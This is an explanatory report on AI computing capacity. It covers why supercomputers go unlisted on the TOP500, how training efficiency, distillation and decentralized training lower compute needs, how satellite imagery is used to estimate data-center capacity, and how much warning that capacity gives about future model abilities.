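Companies rarely explain why they stay off the list. *Colossus versus El Capitan* suggests that some owners don't consider a ranking part of their mission, while others may have a network too weak or a machine too unstable to produce a good score. The cost of machine time is unlikely to be the obstacle. At 8.9 exaflop/s, Colossus could solve LineShine's system of equations in a little over an hour, which would use up about $200,000 of the hardware's value. Preparing the run would take engineers longer, and competitors would learn from the result how well the machine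 works.

China's largest machines were missing from the TOP500 list for about a decade. In the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500* (2022), Dongarra said the organizers had received no benchmark runs from two new Chinese machines, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe 3. Scientific papers have since described some of what the list left out. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) describes a new Sunway machine with 102,400 processors of 13.8 trillion FLOP/s each. Its total peak is 1.4 exaflop/s at 64 bits, which is higher than JUPITER's.

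Lockwood's *ISC'26 recap* (2026) describes a talk that James Lin, vice director of the high-performance computing center at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gave at a conference in Hamburg in June 2026. Lin showed a slide that matched Chinese entries on the TOP500 with institutions on the US government's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. In Lockwood's paraphrase, Lin said that the United States had "turned the Top500 list into a hitlist" and that a Chinese center that published its score lost access to American chips.

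The match alone doesn't prove that publishing a score led to the sanctions, since American officials would probably have taken an interest in China's largest computing centers anyway. But a center that believed publishing had led to sanctions had good reason not to publish, whether or not that belief was correct.

China's return to the top of the list fits Lin's account. LineShine's designers used Chinese processors and a Chinese network, so they had less to lose from a ban on American chips. Another explanation is that disclosure rules applied differently to them. Dongarra told *The New York Times* that people he met in China said the machine had no government funding, so its designers felt free to submit. Lockwood heard that they still had to fight officials for permission.

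The TOP500 list is still an incomplete record of China's supercomputers, even with the submission of LineShine. China had 30 systems on the list in June 2026, according to hpc.ipb.ac.rs' *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and 18 in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The November list shows China with the world's fastest computer but only in seventh place by number of machines.

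### Public machines that train AI models

Scientists use listed machines to train AI models, including large ones. In 2023, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested training a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 of Frontier's graphics processors. They reached about 32% utilization, within the normal range for companies' training runs. The test measured speed, and the researchers did not train the model to completion.

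Switzerland went further with Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released in 2025. They trained the larger, 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens using Alps, which now ranks tenth on the list. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 6.3×10^24 FLOP, a little under a third of the estimate for GPT-4 and about 1/80 of the estimate for Grok 4.

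Newer examples are mostly smaller and more specialized. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports on a 350-million-parameter model that processes computer programs in binary form. Its developers trained it with 256 H100-type chips on TX-GAIN, a Lincoln Laboratory machine that ranked 114th in June 2025. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes training a model with billions of parameters on LineShine and another Chinese exascale machine. The model predicts the forces between atoms.

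These cases show that scientific supercomputers can be suitable for AI, but their owners mainly lack spare capacity. El Capitan could complete the example run in 11 months, which is longer than the limit of about nine months for a worthwhile run. The run would also occupy a US nuclear weapons laboratory's main computer for nearly a year. Public machines usually serve many research groups at once, so even a fast one rarely has room for a single very long job.

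### What the list measures well, and what would make it useful for AI

The TOP500 is still the best long-term record of large scientific computers. Its organizers have used the same test for 33 years. Unlike a published chip count, a good score proves that a machine's processors and network can work together on one problem for hours. Lockwood noted that when JUPITER passed one exaflop/s in 2025, all 5,884 of its nodes (separate computers) appeared to have run for more than two hours without a failure.

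The HPL score is a less reliable guide to how fast a machine does scientific work, because many simulations spend most of their time waiting for memory, while HPL does not. LineShine ranks first in the world on HPCG, a benchmark closer to such work, with 0.022 exaflop/s, or 1% of its HPL score. Dongarra reports a similar speed, 0.024 exaflop/s, for a simulation on LineShine that has as many neurons and connections as a human brain but does not copy the wiring of any particular brain.

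A list that tracked AI capacity would rank machines by low-precision speed. It could use the HPL-MxP benchmark if the organizers fixed the precision, so that 16-bit and 8-bit scores were no longer ranked together. They may soon have a chance to change the rules, because the computing society ACM is taking over the list from its founders. Lockwood hopes the handover will revive the list.

A better benchmark would achieve little unless the owners of the largest AI machines ran it. Pilz and colleagues point out that MLPerf, a benchmark suite for AI hardware, also depends on voluntary submissions and receives too few to show trends. Companies could start by reporting the number and type of chips at each site, which TOP500's submission form already requests, without running a benchmark. Multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip gives the site's peak speed at any precision,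 so Epoch AI would no longer have to estimate it from satellite images of cooling equipment.

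## Can smaller or scattered machines do the same training?

A complete list of the largest sites would still leave out a lot of training if developers could get the same results from a much smaller machine, or from many machines in different places. Better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability, and several groups have already trained models on computers far apart.

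### How fast training gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a model needs to reach a given level of ability. If an old method takes 9×10^24 FLOP to reach a certain test score and a new one takes 3×10^24, efficiency has tripled. Despite the name, the measure also includes gains from better training data.

The simplest way to measure how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls is to choose a score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and compare those amounts over time. Few models have both a known training compute and comparable scores, so these trend lines often rest on a handful of points. Researchers can instead fit one formula for compute, date and performance to hundreds of results. This uses more data, but the usual formula wrongly assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time.

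The most widely quoted estimate, about threefold a year, comes from such a formula. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted it to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months. Their 90% interval is 2 to 22 months, equivalent to between 64-fold and 1.5-fold a year.

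Anson Ho, who led that study, now thinks the rate is higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but guesses that the rate is about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

Suppose a training run needs all of Colossus 2, roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The table shows what share of that machine a run of the same length would need to get the same result in later years.

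| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years | H100-equivalents after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 184,000 |
| 3× | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/27 | 55,000 |
| 10× | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | 1,500 |

If the computing power needed for the same training fell threefold a year, a site smaller than the record holder of August 2024 would be enough after three years. If it fell tenfold a year, a mid-sized company could rent the chips by then.

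### Does the gain depend on scale?

The table assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute on a small machine as on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small transformers alongside LSTMs, the type of language model that transformers replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the two models' scaling curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the trend level of training compute for notable models in 2023, gives a saving of about 350-fold.

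They estimate that two changes produced 88% of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch to transformers, and the other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it. Both help more as compute grows. The other improvements they tested, such as better optimizers, together raised efficiency less than tenfold. By these estimates, efficiency rose about 2.1-fold a year for developers whose compute grew along that trend, while a developer training with only 10^16 FLOP gained perhaps 20-fold over the whole period.

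The weak point is the extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the conclusion concerns runs 100,000 times as large.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the best-known open training recipe of each year from 2019 to 2025 with a public text collection from each year, and trained models on these combinations using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed for a fixed score 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Small developers can easily copy the improvement in data, since anybody can download a well-filtered text collection. But Patel and Han suspect that filtering helps small models most, because a large model has the capacity to learn from poor text as well.

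They measured a combined gain of only 1.57-fold a year. They give several reasons why this is below threefold, including that some improvements help only at larger scales than they could test.

Repeating these experiments with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP would largely settle whether the dependence on scale is real. It would be real if a new method's advantage over an old one kept growing across that range. The largest of these runs would take about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilization, which a leading laboratory could easily spare.

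For the next few years, the dispute matters much less to the example than to the question of whether a few dozen chips will ever be enough. A twenty-seventh of a 72-day run on Colossus 2 is still about 2×10^26 FLOP, far above the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues expect the gains to fade.

### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known example of cheap training is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, publishing the cost. The run took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for export to China. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.6 million.

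DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter used per token, the run took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Colossus could do that in half a day. In *Are open models catching up*, a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

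GPT-4 came out 21 months before DeepSeek-V3 and took an estimated 6.4 times as much compute to train. This is close to the 6.8-fold saving expected over that time from the usual estimate that training efficiency triples each year. Since DeepSeek-V3 was also the better model, the true efficiency gain was somewhat larger than 6.4-fold.

The $5.6 million covers only the final run. It excludes salaries, the experiments that led to the design, and the purchase of the machine, which had about 2,000 chips and would have cost about $70 million at Colossus's price per chip. The machine had a hundredth as many chips as Colossus and would not have appeared in any ranking of the largest sites, but it produced a model close to the best of its year.

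### How far behind are open-weight models?

DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. Most companies that release such models have much less compute than the leading developers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones therefore shows how much a large machine helps.

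Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of combined benchmarks, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete.

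Open models are probably further behind than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer lag is probably more accurate.

Ordinary efficiency gains cannot explain how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute stay this close to them. If efficiency improves threefold a year, waiting 93 days reduces the compute a developer needs by a factor of 1.3. If it improves tenfold a year, the factor is 1.8. Even waiting ten months at the threefold rate reduces it by a factor of only 2.5. Followers must have some other advantage, or the leaders must be using much of their extra compute for things other than the models they sell.

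### Why followers need less compute

Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, measured how fast followers catch up by tracking the least training compute used to reach each of a series of scores on a combined benchmark index between 2023 and 2025. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, so the method is very noisy. One commenter objected that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute per answer.

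The same commenter made a forecast that could test the rate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train. The commenter expected somebody to match its score within a year using about 3×10^23 FLOP, about one-thirteenth as much. Reliable compute estimates for the small models of 2026 would show whether anyone did.

Distillation is probably the followers' largest advantage. Strictly, the word means training a small model to copy the probabilities a large one gives to every possible next token. Developers now also use it for a simpler method, in which they ask a strong model many questions and train a weaker one on the answers, so the weaker model learns from worked solutions that somebody else paid to discover.

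DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, using models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series as the students. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that much text takes about 8×10^20 FLOP, which a hundred H100s could finish in under six hours. Training R1 took an estimated 4×10^24 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much. The comparison leaves out the student's pretraining, which Alibaba had already done.

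The student scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. Smaller students scored 55.5% at 7 billion parameters and 28.9% at 1.5 billion.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, of training on Claude's answers. MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens. Developers who are behind also benefit from knowing what works. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information about the system was public.

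Overall, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad set of abilities, and by much more for a narrow one. It doubts that this saving can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Researchers could get a better estimate by training two copies of one base model with equal compute, only one of them on answers from a leading developer's model, and comparing the two on private benchmarks.

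Distillation also requires a finished teacher model, which matters for anyone monitoring the large machines. Cheap copies can quickly gain a new ability, but someone must first train a model that has it. A leading developer can also delay copying by keeping its best model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

### Why distance slows training down

A developer that can't build one large machine might connect many smaller ones, but exchanging results between them is difficult. Groups of chips that train copies of one model have to average their changes to every parameter after each batch of text, before any can start on the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, this happens several times a second.

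Each exchange sends one number for every parameter, so it is roughly as large as the model. A typical home connection uploads 60 million bits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take eight days over such a connection. Training requires about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take 5,000 years.

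DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, makes exchanges rare. Every site starts with the same parameters and trains alone on its own text for up to 500 steps. It then sends out only the total change in its parameters. The sites average these changes, use the average to update the shared model, and start again from the result. In its simplest form, the update is:

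**new shared parameters = old shared parameters + outer step size × average change across sites**

In practice, the update also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send one five-hundredth as much data. They can reduce this further by sending each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, and by sending one part of the model while they continue to train the rest.

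This method loses some quality because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them doesn't fully undo this. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a single site to match its performance. Nobody has tested the method with anywhere near that many sites.

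### Volunteers on the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes scattered training by large cloud companies, which link their own data centers, from training by communities, which work over the internet without central control. The community projects are still small.

In INTELLECT-1, one of the largest training runs on scattered machines, the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which took 6×10^22 FLOP. The contributors' machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results, so they lost about 16% of the time. The loss of quality seems modest too, since Epoch AI estimates that the model is about as capable as a Qwen model from the same period that took a similar amount of compute.

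The startup Nous Research has trained a larger model this way, with 40 billion parameters. DiLoCo requires each site to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Another startup, Pluralis, avoided this requirement by splitting an 8-billion-parameter model among the participants. With a split model, participants have to pass along intermediate results constantly, and Pluralis had to compress these up to 100-fold.

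All these runs used at most 6×10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. The most powerful network that Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 was Covenant AI's Templar, which was training a 72-billion-parameter model at about 9×10^17 useful FLOP/s. That is about a three-hundredth of what a leading AI data center could deliver. But if Templar kept up that speed for 100 days, it would complete 7.8×10^24 FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

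Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pretraining does. Each participant needs a recent copy of the model, but can work on problems alone and send back only its attempts. For INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to produce attempts. These machines did four times as much computation as the ones that updated the model. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, they can move more of their compute away from the main site.

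The computation used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. Epoch AI calculates that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years at those rates, but doubts that the networks can find enough chips. One precedent it considered is Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. It peaked at 2.4×10^18 FLOP/s, which would be enough to train a model like GPT-4 in 100 days. The other is the Bitcoin network, which contains equipment worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a gigawatt AI site. Bitcoin chips can't train AI models, so this example shows only how much money a network without an owner can attract when it pays its members.

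Falling compute requirements bring older models within the volunteers' reach. If requirements fall threefold a year, matching DeepSeek-V3 would take about 3.7×10^23 FLOP in December 2026, less than the largest internet runs had already used a year earlier. A project of that size could still just manage it if scattered training raised the requirement 1.5-fold, but not if it raised it sixfold. Training two copies of a model with about 100 billion parameters, one at a single site and one across dozens, would show which figure is more accurate.

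### A company's linked campuses

A large company can avoid most of these compromises by laying its own cable. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run of 5×10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's. The run would need 10 gigawatts, more than any utility is ready to supply in one place. The plan therefore divides the run among 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and connects them in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of fiber.

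As in ordinary training, the sites exchange results after every batch. To finish the run in 100 days, they have to process a batch every 4.8 seconds. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. Sending the results for a model with 72 trillion parameters takes about 190 milliseconds more, if each link carries 6×10^15 bits a second. Even if all computation stopped during the exchange, the run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

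| | Linked campuses (Epoch AI's hypothetical run) | Internet training (INTELLECT-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Private fiber, 6×10^15 bits a second | Public internet |
| Time between exchanges | About 5 seconds | About 38 minutes |
| Time lost to exchanges | At most 5% | About 16% |
| Training compute | 5×10^28 FLOP | 6×10^22 FLOP |

The calculation assumes that engineers can already coordinate the chips within each site, which may be harder than connecting the sites. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that runs above about 2×10^28 FLOP could not finish efficiently within three months on the technology of the time, because moving data would take longer than the arithmetic. The hypothetical run is more than twice that size. Faster links between chips would raise the limit, but laying cable between cities would not.

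Distributed training already exists on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft plans to go further and is building a network to connect its largest AI sites, including the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, for "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions" (Azure is its cloud service).

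Such a network can make the ranking of single sites misleading. Fairwater Atlanta has about 769,000 H100-equivalents. If Microsoft linked it to a second site of the same size, the pair would have slightly more capacity than Colossus 2, though neither site would lead the ranking. Anyone tracking the largest machines would have to add up the sites that each company has linked. That is possible in principle, because each site in Epoch AI's plan draws at least 300 megawatts, as much as the original Colossus. It would be harder to find out which sites are being used for the same model.

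Epoch AI expects companies to keep building single campuses as long as they can get enough power. Linked sites have more parts that can fail and need permits from more authorities. Future training methods might also need more communication between sites than long cables allow. A confirmed record-size model trained across distant campuses would show that companies' preference had changed, but no company has announced one yet.

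### Do the leaders stay ahead?

More efficient training methods also help whoever owns the largest machine. If a method lets a small developer match today's best model with a third of the compute, it lets the leader train as if its machine were three times as large. If both use it, a leader with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage. If the gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the leader's effective advantage grows.

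The largest machine is growing as well. If its capacity keeps rising 3.3-fold a year and training efficiency threefold, then in three years a training run that fills today's largest site will need only about a thousandth of the capacity of the largest site at that time. The operator of that site can use the rest to train a better model.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, offer statistical support for this. They analyzed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, and separated the effect of training compute from the effects of shared progress, each company's own methods and differences between individual models. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Methods mattered much more for models below the top. The least compute that any major developer used to reach a fixed, modest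 score fell 50-fold in about two years.

Their figure for the best models depends on uncertain inputs. They estimate that the top model's training compute rose almost 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Llama 2 took about 8×10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4×10^27, which is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and probably far too high. An inflated figure would exaggerate the role of compute and make GPT-4.5 look inefficient for its size, as it does in their results.

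A large machine probably keeps its owner ahead by months rather than years, and the lead does not stop others from reaching the same level later. For a dangerous ability, the date when a small machine is enough to train it may matter as much as the date when the largest machine first is. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that legal limits on training compute would therefore have to keep falling.

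The next few years should test how much their machines help the leading companies stay ahead. American companies are building much larger sites than their Chinese rivals, who make most of the best open-weight models. If compute decides who leads, those models should fall further behind on private benchmarks as the gap in machine size widens. Mozilla's figures suggest the opposite so far, since the length of task that models can complete has doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

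## How much warning does the growth of the largest machines give?

A large data center takes a year or more to build and is hard to hide, so a government that watches construction could in principle learn of a larger AI model before anyone trains it. To do so, it has to find the site, estimate its capacity, work out how large a training run the owner will do there, and predict what the resulting model will be able to do. Observers can estimate capacity well, at least in the United States, but machine size is a poor predictor of a model's abilities.

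### Measuring a data center from above

Epoch AI's researchers learn of most sites from company announcements and news reports, then buy satellite images of them. They can tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its rows of backup generators and cooling units with fans, and by the substation that connects it to the grid.

The cooling units are the most useful feature, because chips turn almost all the power they draw into heat. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which relates the number and size of the fans to the heat that a unit can remove. The power then follows:

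**power of computing equipment = heat removed per unit × number of units / cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. Their modeled cooling capacity is 210.5 megawatts. Converting the water-handling capacity stated in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure.

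Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of servers and network equipment. It usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. Companies sometimes later publish figures that can be used to check these estimates. In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2, enough for about 200 megawatts. SpaceX reported in a filing to investors that the site's first group had about 110,000 chips, with servers drawing 210 megawatts. Networking and other equipment brings the total to 239 megawatts, so the estimate from the chillers was about a sixth too low.

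Epoch AI expects 80% of its capacity estimates for the largest sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth, and 80% of its opening dates to be within three months. Record capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, so a factor of 1.3 is less than three months of growth. An error that small hardly matters to a government that wants a year's notice.

Permits can reveal a site even earlier than its cooling units do. Backup generators burn diesel, so a builder in the United States normally needs an air quality permit, and the application may include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to full operation, while Epoch AI says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Colossus 2 had its first chips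 running eight months after contractors began clearing land and reached 1.1 million H100-equivalents eight months after that, though it had a head start because the land lay next to an existing building.

### How good the forecasts have been

When Epoch AI launched its tracker in November 2025 with *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it forecast that Colossus 2 would grow from about 278,000 H100-equivalents to 1.4 million in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for August 2026 was 1,112,000, and its figure for late 2026 is 1,475,000, about 5% above the forecast. That is close for a site that had to grow fivefold in a year, but Epoch AI produced both the forecast and the estimate used to check it.

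Epoch AI's other forecasts were less accurate. In June 2026, it expected three more sites to have about a million H100-equivalents each by mid-November. Stargate Abilene reached that level, partly because Epoch AI corrected an earlier estimate. Meta's Prometheus had only 770,000. The site that the data center company QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to open with 990,000, but it didn't appear among the five largest in late 2026, so it is probably behind schedule.

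Growth that comes earlier than forecast is a more serious problem for an observer than a delay, which gives the observer more time. In August, Epoch AI expected the next expansion of Colossus 2 in February 2027, but about half of it was already in place by late 2026.

### What the satellites miss

In September 2026, Epoch AI's tracker covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The estimate for December 3 was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Much of the missing capacity is probably at sites below 100 megawatts, which rarely make the news. Epoch AI searched for the largest sites first, so it has probably missed few record-setting sites. The missing capacity matters more if a developer links several smaller sites to train one model.

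Some large sites are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI's model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Few outsiders could repeat the work behind such estimates to check them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, and SemiAnalysis sells its own model to companies.

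Sites outside the United States are harder still to assess, because fewer permits are public. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The researchers excluded the northern zone because its roofs have too few cooling towers for dense AI servers, and estimated that four buildings in the other zones could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment.

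They then used images to judge which buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts" because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. These signs indicate that three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026.

The chips inside are the least certain part. Cottier and Bye matched the opening dates to Huawei's chip sales four months earlier and estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is nearly four times the bottom, a much wider spread than for the largest American sites.

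Even so, an observer would have had plenty of notice of Horinger. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first AI building opened 20 months later. Epoch AI expects the site to have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, fewer than Colossus had in early 2025. The error in the estimate is far too small for Horinger to be a rival to Colossus 2, though an undiscovered site elsewhere in China could be one.

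Satellite images show little about who uses a site or what they use it for. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, with about 123,000 H100-equivalents, whose chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in the same region, and Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets on 160,000 Huawei Chips to Power AI Push* reports that they will mainly run finished models. Such a site would look the same from orbit if DeepSeek used it for training.

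### From a machine to a training run

Capacity sets only an upper limit on what a developer can train. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, Colossus 2 could complete about 7×10^27 FLOP in 72 days, about 15 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Yet Anthropic, which rents part of the site, used less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the models it released in 2026. An observer who knew only the exact capacity of Colossus 2 could therefore overestimate the compute used to train a model by a factor of 70 or more.

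Past behavior narrows that range. From 2019 to 2025, the leading company machines had about ten times the speed that the largest known training runs needed, and the speed needed grew 3.4-fold a year. If it keeps growing at that rate, the largest run will need all of today's largest machine after:

**lead time = ln(margin) / ln(growth per year) = ln(10) / ln(3.4) ≈ 1.9 years**

Construction adds one to three and a half years, so an observer who sees the land being cleared would have roughly three to five years before a training run used the whole finished site.

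That figure is optimistic. It assumes that the largest known run is the largest there is, and a secret run three times as large would reduce it by 11 months. It also assumes that developers don't make up for using a smaller share of the machine by training for longer.

Most importantly, the formula assumes smooth growth, but people choose the size of a training run. An owner could train one model on the whole machine as soon as it opens. According to Glenn Lockwood, this is roughly what happened with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released nine months after Microsoft announced that the machine was ready.

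Shared use also shortens the lead time. The tenfold margin compares a training run with the whole site, but customers and finished models may already take up much of it, in which case the training run reaches the limit of the free capacity sooner.

| Share of the site free for one training run | Margin left | Lead time at 3.4-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 1.9 years |
| Half | 5 | 1.3 years |
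| 30% | 3 | 11 months |
| 20% | 2 | 7 months |
| 10% | 1 | none |

When free capacity runs out, the developer can build more or take back capacity from other uses. Outsiders will see only the construction. For example, SpaceX can end Anthropic's contract for the Colossus sites on 90 days' notice, so SpaceXAI could gain a great deal of training capacity within three months without building anything.

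### From a training run to an ability

An observer who knew the exact size of the next training run could use scaling laws to make a good estimate of the model's prediction error. But the observer would want to know what the model could do, such as whether it could break into a power company's network or run a research project alone.

The best-known measure of general ability over time comes from METR, the organization that tests AI systems on software tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results:

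**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)**

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Over the same 20 months, the capacity of the largest machine grew about sevenfold, from Colossus to Colossus 2. Training compute may have grown even less. Vladimir Nesov's tentative figure for Anthropic's Fable 5, from June 2026, is below Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released 11 months earlier.

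However, a tenfold increase in time horizon does not represent the same amount of progress as a tenfold increase in computing capacity. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes some of the earlier progress look faster than it was. This doesn't explain the rise from 1 hour to 27 hours, because Fithian found that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take.

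The length of the time horizons is less certain than the trend. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The estimates are weakest for long tasks, because in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

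A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work were harder by a constant factor, the doubling time would stay the same and only the dates would shift. But Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. Four months is a short period, but if the difference lasts, METR's trend overstates how fast AI is becoming useful for long projects.

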